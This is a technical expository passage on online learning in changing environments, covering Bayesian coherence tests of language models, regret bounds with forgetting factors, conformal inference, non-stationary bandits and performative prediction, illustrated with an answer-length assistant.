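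### The martingale test

Coherence can be tested without knowing the true rate. If an agent expects to hold a different belief tomorrow, on average, it should already hold that belief today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale:

average of the belief k steps from now, given what the agent knows now = the belief now

Suppose the assistant estimates an 80% chance that a search will succeed, based on eight successes and two failures. A success would raise the estimate to 9/11, or 81.8%, and a failure would lower it to 8/11, or 72.7%. The assistant expects a success with probability 0.8, so its expected next estimate is 0.8 × 81.8% + 0.2 × 72.7% = 80%. Either result will change the estimate, but the expected change is zero.

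This form of the test requires a fixed target, because an assistant that has reason to think the tool is deteriorating should expect its estimate of the success rate to fall.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the test with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A language model could predict the result for patient 51 directly, or first invent results for other missing patients and then predict it. The invented results contain no new information, so the average prediction over many sets of them should equal the direct one.

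They ran similar tests on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In one experiment, each model saw 50 random zeros and ones and then continued the series. Over the next 25 values, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 values, more of them fell outside that range. With Gaussian random numbers, all the models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a simple medical task described in words.

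Small errors that accumulate may explain part of the difference between short and long continuations. Falck and colleagues point out that if a model departs from Bayesian updating with probability p at each step, it does so at least once in m steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With p = 0.01, this is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Their results rule out exact Bayesian updating in these models, but the short tests on zeros and ones suggest that the models can approximate it fairly well.

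A model can pass the test without giving all its evidence equal weight. The rule in the coin-flip paper, which multiplies all the counts by the forgetting factor, also passes. With a factor of 0.95, an estimate of 80% rises to 81.9% after a success or falls to 72.4% after a failure, and the average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 80%. The power rule fails because it pulls the belief towards 50% even when no evidence arrives.

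The way uncertainty changes as data accumulate can also reveal discounting. If the target is fixed, an undiscounted belief should keep narrowing, while a discounted one stops once old data lose weight as fast as new data add it. Falck and colleagues found that the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian learner's. Discounting would have this effect, but so would other inefficient uses of the data.

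### Beliefs that move without new evidence

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked a model the same question up to 100 times in a row, adding each answer to its context, and calculated the probability it gave each option at each step. The only new material was the model's own answers, so its average probabilities should have stayed the same.

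On a commonsense question, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. One gives the model a few seed answers that it produced earlier when asked the question normally. The other is fine-tuning with a self-consistency loss, which trains the model to make its early probabilities match those it would reach a few answers later. Both reduced the drift on three sets of questions, and combining them reduced it most.

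The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of commonsense questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 |
| One seed answer | 74.0% | 0.152 |
| Five seed answers | 78.0% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed answer | 78.0% | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned, five seed answers | 77.0% | 0.067 |
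| Asked once in the normal way | 78.0% | 0.107 |

Seed answers mostly repair damage from the repeated-answer prompt, since five of them only bring accuracy back to normal. Here they also reduce drift but make calibration worse. Fine-tuning with five seeds gives the best calibration in this table, but the pattern varies between question sets. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistent with itself and still have the wrong level of confidence.

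The prompt instructs the model to draw each answer independently and to ignore its previous ones. The early drift may therefore reflect difficulty with this unusual instruction as well as an unstable belief about the question.

Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on this kind of drift. If the KL divergence between the model's predictions for any two future answers never exceeds ε, their proof implies that the expected change in the probability of any option is at most √(ε/2), or about 7 percentage points for ε = 0.01. But the fine-tuning compares predictions only up to six answers ahead, so it doesn't guarantee the theorem's condition for longer sequences.

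The bound covers only changes in belief that the model's own answers cause. It does not limit how far a user's false statement could move the belief, and the fine-tuning stabilises false beliefs as readily as true ones. An agent that saves its conclusions and reads them back later could therefore be stable while repeating the same mistake.

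## Guarantees that assume nothing about how the data change

The ultimate bounds above hold only if the target moves slowly and the noise stays within a limit. Online learning theory requires neither condition. The data may be any sequence, even one that an opponent picks to make the agent fail.

No agent can promise a small loss on every sequence. If a coin toss decides whether each user of the answer-length assistant wants 100 or 300 words, no method can beat answering with 200 words every time, on average. The theory therefore compares the agent's total loss with that of a benchmark and calls the difference regret. Static regret uses the best single value in hindsight:

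static regret = Σ ½(yₜ − θₜ)² − min over θ of Σ ½(yₜ − θ)²

The agent must choose θₜ before it sees yₜ. Once it sees yₜ, it can calculate the loss that every other length would have given, which it could not do from a thumbs-down on one answer. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the agent's average loss is, in the long run, no worse than that of the best fixed value.

Simple methods achieve this. In *Trading-Off Static and Dynamic Regret in Online Least-Squares and Beyond*, Yuan and Lamperski (2019) cite the standard results that versions of gradient descent keep static regret within a multiple of √T for convex losses, and within a multiple of log T if the losses also curve upwards at some minimum rate. For linear models, the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth (VAW) forecaster does as well without any limit on the data or the parameters. It is plain RLS, except that before each prediction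 it adds a made-up observation with the current input and a feedback of zero. If the assistant estimates a single length with P₀ = 1, no request exceeds 300 words and the best fixed length is 200, its static regret after 10,000 answers is at most 2 + 4.5 ln(10,001), which is about 43, or 0.004 per answer.

But the best fixed value may be poor. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2024) gives the example of a signal that is −1 for the first half of the run and +1 for the second. For the assistant, suppose the first 1,000 users want 100 words and the next 1,000 want 300. The best fixed length is 200 words, with a total loss of 1,000. An agent that predicts the running average of past requests has almost the same total loss, so its static regret is about 1, but its prediction is still 100 words too short at the end.

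Dynamic regret uses a comparison sequence u₁, u₂, … that may change over time:

dynamic regret = Σ ½(yₜ − θₜ)² − Σ ½(yₜ − uₜ)²

The path length V is the total distance the comparison sequence moves, Σ |uₜ − uₜ₋₁|. Here the natural sequence is 1 for the first half and 3 for the second. It has no loss and a path length of 2.

| Agent | Total loss | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
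| Running average | 1,001 | 1 | 1,001 |
| Constant gain of 0.2 | 5.6 | −994 | 5.6 |

A dynamic regret bound holds for every comparison sequence, but it is larger for sequences that move more. The comparison sequence doesn't have to be the true target, and it shouldn't simply copy the feedback. If independent ratings scatter around a fixed length with a standard deviation of 1, a sequence that copies them has zero loss but moves by 1.13 per step on average. After 1,000 answers its path length is about 1,130, even though nothing has changed.

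### From a forgetting factor to a regret bound

Yuan and Lamperski prove what RLS with a forgetting factor λ achieves on an arbitrary sequence:

dynamic regret ≤ a₁T ln(1/λ) + a₂ ln(1/(1 − λ)) + a₃V/(1 − λ) + a₄

where a₁ to a₄ are positive constants. The first term is the price of forgetting. Since ln(1/λ) is close to 1 − λ, it is roughly T divided by the effective memory. The third term is the price of remembering, because each movement of the comparison makes the data in memory misleading. The second grows only slowly with the memory.

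The proof has conditions, but none on how the data change. The estimate and the comparison must stay in a known bounded, convex set, so the algorithm adds a projection to ordinary RLS. The losses must have bounded gradients and be exp-concave, which means roughly that they curve enough in the direction of their gradient. Squared errors on bounded data meet this condition.

For any fixed λ below 1, the first term grows in proportion to T, so λ has to be closer to 1 for longer runs if the average regret is to vanish. Yuan and Lamperski set λ = 1 − T^(−β), with β between 0 and 1. Static regret is then at most of order T^(1−β), and dynamic regret at most of order T^(1−β) + T^β V, apart from a logarithmic term. The table gives the values of these expressions for T = 10,000, with all constants set to 1.

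| β | λ | Fixed comparison | Path length 2 | Path length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 100 | 300 | 10,100 |
| 0.75 | 0.999 | 10 | 2,010 | 100,010 |

A long memory gives the best guarantee if nothing changes but by far the worst if much does. If the developer knows V in advance, choosing λ to suit it reduces dynamic regret to the order of √(TV), or log T if V is close to zero. Yuan and Lamperski also describe a method for unknown V, which runs several versions with different forgetting factors and weights their estimates by performance.

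For exp-concave losses on a bounded set, the bound can grow more slowly than √(TV). According to Jacobsen and Cutkosky, Baby and Wang's algorithm achieves T^(1/3)V^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For T = 10,000 and V = 2, that is 34 instead of 141 before constants. But the constant in this bound grows as the number of parameters to the power 3.5, so the improvement may disappear for models with more than a few parameters.

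### When the path length grows in proportion to time

If the comparison moves by an average of v per step, then V = vT and √(TV) = √v × T, so the bound no longer guarantees that the regret per step shrinks. No agent can avoid this problem in the coin-toss example. A comparison that follows every request has no loss and moves by 1 per step on average, while every agent loses at least 0.5 per step on average, so its expected dynamic regret is at least T/2. An agent that always answers with 200 words has exactly this expected regret, so a guarantee on this scale gives no reason to learn.

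Jacobsen and Cutkosky prove a general limit on regret for linear regression. If the feedback never exceeds Y in size, always predicting zero has a regret of at most TY²/2 over T rounds against any comparison. Once the comparison varies enough, no algorithm can guarantee regret below a constant fraction of this bound.

Such bounds are also loose in easy cases. Suppose the preferred length moves back and forth between 100 and 300 words, by one word per answer. With exact feedback and a gain of 0.2, the assistant is never more than about five words behind, and its average loss is at most 0.00125. But V is 0.01T, so √(TV) is 0.1 per step, which is 80 times that maximum before constants. Lai and Bernstein's ultimate bound applies here because it assumes a limit on the target's speed, whereas a regret bound must cover the same total movement in its most damaging order.

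### Without prior knowledge of the data

Yuan and Lamperski's algorithm needs to know a set that contains the parameters. Jacobsen and Cutkosky remove this requirement by adding a forgetting factor to the VAW forecaster. Their version also accepts a hint ỹₜ, any guess at the feedback that is available before the prediction. For n parameters, the part of their bound that depends on forgetting is

λP/(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)/λ × (n/2) Σ (yₜ − ỹₜ)²

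P serves as the path length, but it measures movement in loss. Each time the comparison changes, P increases by how much worse the new value would have done than the old one on recent data. A change in a parameter that recent inputs barely involve therefore adds little to P.

In the example of 1,000 users who want 100 words and 1,000 who want 300, P is 2. With hints of zero, the sum of squares is 10,000 and the best λ is about 0.98, a memory of 51 answers. The whole bound is then about 220, well below the running average's actual dynamic regret of 1,001. If the hint is the previous user's request, the sum falls to 5 and the bound to about 7. This kind of hint would help much less with real ratings, because a noisy rating is a poor guess at the next one.

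The best λ depends on data the agent hasn't seen yet, so Jacobsen and Cutkosky run forecasters with different forgetting factors side by side. Another algorithm moves any extreme prediction back to within the largest deviation so far from a reference value, then combines the predictions. For one parameter and 10,000 steps, a grid in which λ/(1 − λ) doubles each time needs 15 forecasters, including one that repeats the hint. The combined forecaster matches the bound for the best λ up to a constant factor. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound's order of growth when movement is measured by P.

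### Discounted regret

Another way to handle change is to keep a fixed comparison but to judge the agent mainly on recent steps. Discounted regret at step t, against a fixed value u, is

Dₜ(u) = Σ λᵗ⁻ˢ [lossₛ(θₛ) − lossₛ(u)]

where the sum runs over all steps s up to t. Zhang, Bombara and Yang (2024), in *Discounted Adaptive Online Learning*, explain the appeal: low regret is of little use if no fixed value does well, and a fixed value is more likely to do well over a short recent window than over the whole history. They also show that, for a known λ, gradient descent with a constant step has the best possible worst case, up to a constant factor.

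In gradient descent, however, the influence of the starting value eventually fades. Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm that discounts old data but not its starting value, such as the parameters of a pre-trained model. Its bound is roughly proportional to the distance between the comparison value and the starting value, so the guarantee is strongest when the right value stays close to the starting one.

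The remaining difficulty is choosing λ. Yang, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Discounted Online Convex Optimization*, assume convex losses with gradients no larger than G and a set of allowed values no wider than W. For a known λ, they show that gradient descent with a suitable constant step keeps discounted regret below

WG√2 / √(1 − λ)

The usual approach of running several learners and favouring the best one fails when λ is unknown, because each λ defines a different measure of "best". Yang and colleagues instead combine the learners one at a time, from the longest memory to the shortest, using a rule that protects the guarantees for longer memories at each step. The resulting bound holds for a range of λ at once and is larger by a factor of order √(log T).

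The theorem settles whether adapting to an unknown λ is possible in principle, but its constants limit its practical use. For T = 10,000, it covers only memories of at least 295 observations, so it gives no guarantee for an agent with a memory of 100. The factor √2 becomes about 27, and for memories below about 740 the bound exceeds the largest discounted regret that any agent could have.

Discounted and dynamic regret are closely related. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction*, start from an exact identity that Ahn and colleagues published in 2024:

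dynamic regret = (1 − λ) Σ Dₜ(uₜ) + λD_T(u_T) + λ Σ [Dₜ(uₜ) − Dₜ(uₜ₊₁)]

The first sum runs over all T steps and the second over all but the last. If the comparison value never moves, the second sum is zero. When it moves, the agent's own losses cancel in the brackets, leaving only how much worse the new value would have done than the old one on past data, with old data discounted. This difference is at most G/(1 − λ) times the distance moved. A method that does well against fixed values on recent data therefore also does well against values that move slowly.

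Substituting a finished discounted bound into the identity can give a much weaker guarantee. With the bound for a known λ above, the best choice of λ gives a dynamic regret of order T^(2/3)V^(1/3), or 585 for T = 10,000 and V = 2, compared with 141 for √(TV). This happens because the finished bound adds a term for the distance to the comparison again at every step. Xie and colleagues apply the reduction earlier, while that term is still separate from the term for the estimate's own movement, so the distance term is added only once if it doesn't change over time. They recover Jacobsen and Cutkosky's result for linear regression with a shorter proof and obtain a new guarantee for logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. They also use the reduction to analyse Adam, an optimiser widely used to train neural networks.

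### Long-run averages

Some guarantees need no comparison at all. The earlier link between average error and displacement is one case of a result that holds for any loss. In gradient descent with a constant step size η, each step moves the estimate by η times the gradient, in the opposite direction. Adding up T steps gives

average gradient = (first estimate − last estimate) / (ηT)

If the estimate stays within a range of width W, the average gradient is at most W/(ηT) in size, so it goes to zero as T grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this property gradient equilibrium. The individual gradients don't have to shrink, and the losses don't have to be convex.

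For the squared loss, the gradient is the prediction error with its sign reversed, so the average error goes to zero. Other losses give other guarantees. With the quantile loss, for example, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates at different rates, the estimate exceeds the feedback a chosen fraction of the time in the long run.

With one parameter, the estimate stays bounded if every gradient beyond a distance h from zero pushes it back towards zero and no gradient is larger than L. Its distance from zero then never exceeds the larger of h and its starting distance by more than ηL. With two or more parameters, the gradients can also push the estimate sideways, so that it spirals outwards. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that its distance from zero may then grow like √T. The average gradient still goes to zero, but only at the rate 1/√T.

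Step sizes that shrink like 1/√t can achieve both gradient equilibrium and vanishing static regret under suitable conditions. But the agent then responds more and more slowly to change, much like plain RLS.

### Removing bias from a fixed model

Developers can use this result without retraining a model. If the model predicts fₜ, the agent adds a correction θₜ to the prediction and updates it after each observation:

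θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(yₜ − fₜ − θₜ)

Suppose θ starts at zero, η is at most 1 and the model's own errors never exceed b. The correction is then always a weighted average of zero and past errors, so it can't exceed b either. The average error of the corrected predictions is therefore at most b/(ηT), however the data change.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on Gemma2-2B, a language model with two billion parameters that they had trained on about 10,000 pairs of responses to predict how helpful people would find a response. They corrected its predictions one at a time on about 1,000 validation pairs. The average bias moved towards zero, faster with larger steps, and the average loss changed little.

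By this identity, the average bias over a run of this length depends strongly on the step size. If a model's predictions are all too high by the same amount, the average bias over 1,000 steps is 63% of the original with a step size of 0.001, 10% with 0.01 and 2% with 0.05. These are among the step sizes they used across their experiments.

An average bias of zero can hide opposite errors in different groups. The assistant's answers might be 50 words too long for technical questions and 50 too short for an equal number of ordinary ones. One remedy is a separate correction for each group. If the groups don't overlap, the same limit applies to each, with T replaced by the number of observations from that group. For a group that makes up 1% of users, the guarantee therefore takes 100 times as long to reach the same level. Angelopoulos and colleagues ran such a method on hospital records, where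 it drove the bias in predicted length of stay towards zero for every ethnic group and marital status. If groups do overlap, their proof adds a penalty that keeps the corrections small. Like leakage, a fixed penalty can leave some bias. In an experiment that predicted people's preferences between chatbots, a penalty of 0.001 kept the bias from reaching zero.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès applied the same principle to uncertainty in 2021. Suppose the assistant predicts a range for the length that the next user wants, and the developers will accept a miss 10% of the time. Conformal prediction sets the width of such a range from past errors. At a level of 0.1, the range extends as far from the prediction as 90% of past errors. This works if future errors resemble past ones. Adaptive conformal inference also adjusts the level after each user:

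new level = old level + η(0.1 − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the user's preferred length fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.001.

At a level of zero or below, the range includes every length, so a miss is impossible. At a level of 1 or above, the range is empty and a miss is certain. The level therefore always stays between −0.01 and 1.01. Adding up the updates gives

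miss rate − 0.1 = (first level − last level) / (ηT)

If the level starts at 0.1, it can end at most 0.91 away. After 1,000 users, the miss rate is therefore within 0.91/(0.01 × 1,000) = 0.091 of its target, or between 0.9% and 19.1%. After 10,000 users, it is within 0.0091. These bounds hold for any users and any model accuracy.

Larger steps tighten the bound but make the ranges more erratic. When Angelopoulos and colleagues directly adjusted a predicted quantile, again on the hospital data, larger steps brought the miss rate to its target sooner but increased the quantile loss.

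### What a good average can hide

A rule that gives nine users out of ten an unlimited range and the tenth an empty one has a miss rate of exactly 10% without using the data. Adaptive conformal inference can also behave badly while meeting its guarantee. Suppose the level starts at 0.1, the past errors that set the width stay fixed, and 900 users in a row want exactly the predicted length. The level rises to 1 and the range shrinks to zero width. The next 100 users want responses that are longer than predicted by far more than any past error, so the range misses every one of them while the level falls back to 0.1. The miss rate over these 1,000 users is exactly 10%, and the cycle can repeat forever.

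Regret bounds also don't distinguish a short burst of large errors from small errors spread over the whole run. Under squared loss, a single error of 500 words in 10,000 answers adds as much to the average as an error of five words in every answer, even though the large error could do real harm and the small ones would go unnoticed. Jacobsen and Cutkosky reduce the problem by running many forecasters that start at different times, which gives a bound that holds on every stretch of the run at once. But the bound for each stretch includes a term of order log² T, which is about 85 for T = 10,000 before constants, so it can't rule out a burst that lasts only a few answers.

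All these guarantees measure loss by the feedback signal. In the earlier case of biased feedback, where users want 100 words but ratings favor 150, an assistant that settles at 150 has no regret in the long run and an average error of zero. Because the bounds hold even if an opponent writes the ratings, they can't limit how far the assistant ends up from what users want.

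## When the agent's own actions change its data

Regret compares the agent's choices with other choices on the same data, but different choices might have produced different data. An assistant that picks one of two search tools learns only whether the tool it picked succeeded. And if users get used to long answers, the length of an assistant's answers now affects the length they ask for later.

### Options the agent no longer tries

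Suppose search tool A succeeds 80% of the time and tool B 40%. An assistant that always uses the tool with the better record soon settles on A. If B later improves to 95%, the assistant's data don't change, so no update method could detect the improvement. In the notation of recursive least squares, the input is (1, 0) when the assistant uses A and (0, 1) when it uses B. Persistent excitation therefore depends on the assistant's own choices, and it ends when the assistant stops using B.

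Researchers call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who faces several slot machines. A standard solution is the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, which picks the option with the highest value of

success rate so far + √(ξ ln t / N)

where t is the number of choices so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried that option, and ξ is a constant. The second term is a margin for uncertainty. It is large for options with few trials, and it grows slowly while the agent neglects them.

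This works well in a stable world, but the growth is very slow. With ξ = 0.6, the assistant tries B only about 31 times in its first 10,000 searches, and by then the gap between trials is about 2,400 searches. After 100,000 searches, the gap is about 30,000. If B becomes the better tool just after a trial, the assistant keeps using the worse one until the next trial.

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyses two versions of the rule that discard or down-weight old results. Sliding-window UCB calculates both terms from only the last w choices, with ln w in place of ln t once the window is full. Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári had proposed earlier, multiplies the weight of every past result by a forgetting factor at each step and uses a wider margin. In both versions, an option's N shrinks while the agent neglects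 it, so its margin grows until the agent tries it again.

This is the same growth of uncertainty that causes windup. It is harmful when an agent can't choose its inputs, but here it makes the agent collect the missing data. Directional forgetting would probably work badly for an agent that can choose its inputs, because it would preserve the assistant's confidence in B's old record.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and J abrupt changes in T choices, Garivier and Moulines recommend a window of

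w = 2√(T ln T / J)

With two changes in 10,000 searches, the window w is 429 searches. The assistant then tries B about 15 times per window, or 350 times in 10,000 searches if A stays better. Those trials lead to about 140 fewer successful searches, while missing B's improvement for 2,400 searches would lose about 360. The theorem gives a much looser limit of about 3,400 uses of B while B is worse. This limit grows as √(JT ln T), and the one for discounted UCB grows slightly faster, as √(JT) ln T.

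Some of this cost is unavoidable. Garivier and Moulines prove that, under mild conditions, an agent's regret in a stable world limits how well it can do in a changing one:

regret with changes ≥ constant × T / regret without changes

No agent can keep its regret below the order of √T in both a stable world and every changing world. The proof divides a run of T steps into periods. An agent that rarely tries option B in a stable world must hardly try it at all in at least one period, and B could be the best option in just that period. Standard UCB, for example, has regret of order ln T in a stable world, so its regret in some changing world is at least of order T/ln T.

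### The best regret for a given amount of change

A count of abrupt changes is not much use if success rates drift a little at every step. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, instead limit the total movement. At each step they take the largest change in any option's expected reward, and the sum of these changes may not exceed a variation budget V. For K options, the best possible worst-case dynamic regret is then of order

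(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

apart from a factor that is logarithmic in K. For two tools, 10,000 searches and a budget of 3, this is about 840 before constants.

The exponents come from a construction that divides the run into batches of length L and makes one randomly chosen option in each batch better than the rest by 1/√L. An agent needs about L observations to detect a difference of that size, so it loses about 1/√L per step for most of the batch. That adds up to about √L per batch, or T/√L over all T/L batches. Shorter batches would increase the loss, but each new batch uses up 1/√L of the budget V, so L can't be less than about (T/V)^(2/3). At that length the loss is about V^(1/3)T^(2/3), which grows in proportion to T if V does.

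This is worse than the √T rate for a fixed number of abrupt changes, because the budget allows many changes that are too small to detect quickly.

Besbes and colleagues match the limit with a method that runs Exp3 in batches and discards everything it has learned at the end of each batch. Exp3 chooses options at random, favouring those that have done well. It divides each reward by the probability of the choice that earned it, so a rarely picked option gets more credit for each success. In the two-tool example, each batch lasts 249 searches and each tool always has at least a 2.8% chance of use. In simulations with a budget of 3, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67.

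Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, prove that UCB with periodic resets also achieves the best order of regret for a given budget, as does UCB with a sliding window or a discount factor, so restarting isn't essential. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) adds a second budget, for the total variance of the rewards, and identifies cases where the best possible regret is only of order T^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The agent needs both budgets in advance, and few developers would know them. Simpler rules may be enough in practice. The Atari-playing agent in *Agent57* (2020), for example, uses a simplified sliding-window UCB with some random choices added.

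### When answers change what users want

An agent's own actions can change its data, which is a different problem from the independent changes that exploration reveals. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative.

Suppose users of the answer-length assistant adapt to the answers they get. When the estimate is θ, in hundreds of words, they ask for

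1 + sθ

where s measures how strongly the assistant's behaviour affects the target. The usual update becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + g (1 + sθₜ − θₜ)

The estimate stops moving when θ = 1/(1 − s), and each update multiplies its distance from that point by 1 − g(1 − s).

At s = 0.5 the resting point is 2. With a gain of 0.2, the distance to it shrinks by 10% per answer, so the assistant goes from 100 words to nearly 200 in a few dozen answers and stays there. At s = 0.9 it settles at 1,000 words. Once it settles, the tracking error is zero because users get the length they have come to want, so only the displacement measures how far the assistant has shifted their preference.

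At s = 1.1 the formula gives a resting point of −10, and each update increases the estimate's distance from that point by 2%. The estimate passes 1,200 words after 35 answers and is close to 7,000 after 100. Lai and Bernstein's ultimate bound doesn't apply here, because it requires a limit on the target's speed and this target accelerates.

A smaller gain only delays this growth. With a gain of 0.02, the assistant takes about 990 answers to reach 7,000 words. Changing the forgetting factor λ has the same effect, since the gain settles at 1 − λ. Even plain RLS, whose gain tends to zero, doesn't stop the growth, but it gives developers plenty of time to notice the problem. With plain RLS, the assistant needs about 1,600 answers to pass 1,200 words and over a million to pass 3,400.

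The gain matters more if users react against the assistant. At s = −1.5, longer answers make them ask for much shorter ones. An assistant that copies each request lands on the other side of the resting point, 1.5 times as far away as before, so its swings keep growing. With a gain of 0.2, the distance halves at each update and the assistant settles at the resting point.

### The condition for retraining to settle

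Perdomo and colleagues give a condition that covers more general models. In repeated retraining, the developer deploys a model, collects the data that result, finds the model that fits them best, and deploys that one. The condition uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity: the most that the distribution of the data can shift per unit change in the parameters.
- γ, the minimum curvature of the loss.
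- β, a limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.

Each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. That model is the best fit to the data it produces. For squared loss, β equals γ and the condition is ε < 1. Perdomo and colleagues use the same 1 + sθ rule, with ε for s, to show that retraining can fail when ε ≥ 1. It can also fail at any positive sensitivity if the loss has no minimum curvature. In one of their examples, the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a version of the condition for several models that affect one another's data, which reduces to the original when there is only one model.

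The corresponding theorem for gradient steps is more conservative. With a gain of 0.2 in the assistant's example, it guarantees convergence only for s below about 0.38, although the assistant settles for any s from 0 up to 1. In the paper's credit-scoring simulation, loan applicants changed three of their ten recorded features to improve their scores. Gradient steps converged at low sensitivities, even though the theorem's condition never held, and diverged at high ones. A loop that fails the condition is therefore worth investigating, but it isn't necessarily unstable.

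Ordinary feedback may not reveal the sensitivity. If users who get 200 words ask for 320, s could be 1.1, or they could want 320 words whatever length they get. To measure s, a developer could randomly assign users to groups that get different lengths and wait until they are used to them. If the group that gets 100 words then asks for 210 and the group that gets 200 asks for 320, s is 1.1, because 100 more words raised the request by 110.

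A model that retraining leaves unchanged isn't necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts an outcome with probability ½ + θX, and the prediction pushes the true probability in the same direction. If the true probability is ½ + 0.1X + 0.3θX, retraining settles at θ = 0.14, where the predictions are accurate. But the average squared error is lowest at θ = 0.25, where the model predicts 75% for people with X = 1 and the true figure is 67.5%. The exaggerated predictions make people's behaviour more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. An agent that accounted for its own influence when minimising its loss would therefore have a reason to steer people.

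### Leakage against self-reinforcing feedback

Leakage, the constant pull towards an anchor, can restore a bound when s exceeds 1. With the released value 1 as the anchor and a leakage strength of σ, the assistant settles at

θ = (1 + σ) / (1 + σ − s)

provided that σ is greater than s − 1 and the gain isn't too large. If σ is smaller, the estimate still grows without limit. The table shows the result for s = 1.1, in words.

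| Leakage strength | Answers settle at | Users then ask for | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1,200 | 1,420 | 220 |
| 1 | 222 | 344 | 122 |
| 5 | 122 | 235 | 112 |
| Learning switched off | 100 | 210 | 110 |

A strength of 0.2 bounds the length of answers, but at twelve times their length at release. The bound is also sensitive to small errors in s. If s is 1.15 rather than 1.1, the resting point doubles to 2,400 words, and if s is 1.2, there is no resting point. At a strength of 1, the change from 1.1 to 1.15 adds only 13 words to the resting point.

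When s is above 1, each extra word in the answers increases the length users want by more than a word, so the assistant can't catch up by changing the length of its answers. Stronger leakage then reduces both the displacement and the tracking error. When s is between 0 and 1, stronger leakage reduces one but increases the other, as it usually does with an independent target.

Perdomo and colleagues also study a penalty for leaving the starting value. Their guarantee requires a sensitivity below 1, but the table shows that the method can work above that. Their convergence proof uses β only to limit how much the slope of the loss depends on the data, which a penalty on the parameters doesn't affect. The penalty does add σ to the curvature, so the proof supports the weaker condition ε < (γ + σ)/β. For squared loss with γ = β = 1, this is the same requirement, σ > s − 1.

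### Performative reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent's policy can change its environment's rewards and which states follow from which actions. Mandal and others extended repeated retraining to this case in 2023. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the objective for each round as the expected reward minus a penalty on the squared frequencies with which the policy visits each state-action pair. The penalty gives the objective the curvature needed for convergence. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025), Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues prove that several agents learning separately can approach a stable equilibrium, with an extra error term that depends on how strongly they affect their environment.

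These results require limited sensitivity, which is hard to check. If the environment can react abruptly, there may be no stable policy. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. But an agent that predicts ½ or a number just below it with equal probability has an average squared error of about ¼, and no fixed prediction would do better on the outcomes this mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo showed in 2026 that online learning finds such mixtures without any assumption about sensitivity.

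Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, finds that this does not fully carry over to reinforcement learning. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no other policy would earn more, on average, in the environments the mixture produces. Local stability is a weaker condition that weights possible improvements by how often the current policies visit each state. Mandal's algorithm reaches local stability at a rate of 1/√T, however the environment reacts. But Mandal also constructs an environment where a mixture can be perfectly locally stable while every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. The local condition gives little weight to states the agent rarely visits, so it can miss a better course of action for much the same reason that the search assistant misses an improvement in tool B.

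If the agent's influence on transitions between states stays within a range ε, global stability is possible up to an error of order at most γε/(1 − γ)³, where γ is now the discount on future rewards. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this upper bound is 9, ignoring constant factors, while no policy can earn more than 10. Mandal's lower bound, of order γε/(1 − γ), is only 0.09, so the error caused by a small influence remains quite uncertain.

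A stable policy can also perform poorly. In a small simulation in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), repeated retraining started from a policy that chose among four actions at random, and never changed it because it was already stable. An algorithm that accounted for its own influence found a policy with a higher value.

### Models trained on their own outputs

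The feedback is most direct when a model trains on its own outputs. *Context Collapse* (2026) defines model collapse as the loss of quality when a generative model repeatedly trains on data from earlier versions of itself. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), the outputs can become increasingly uniform and meaningless.

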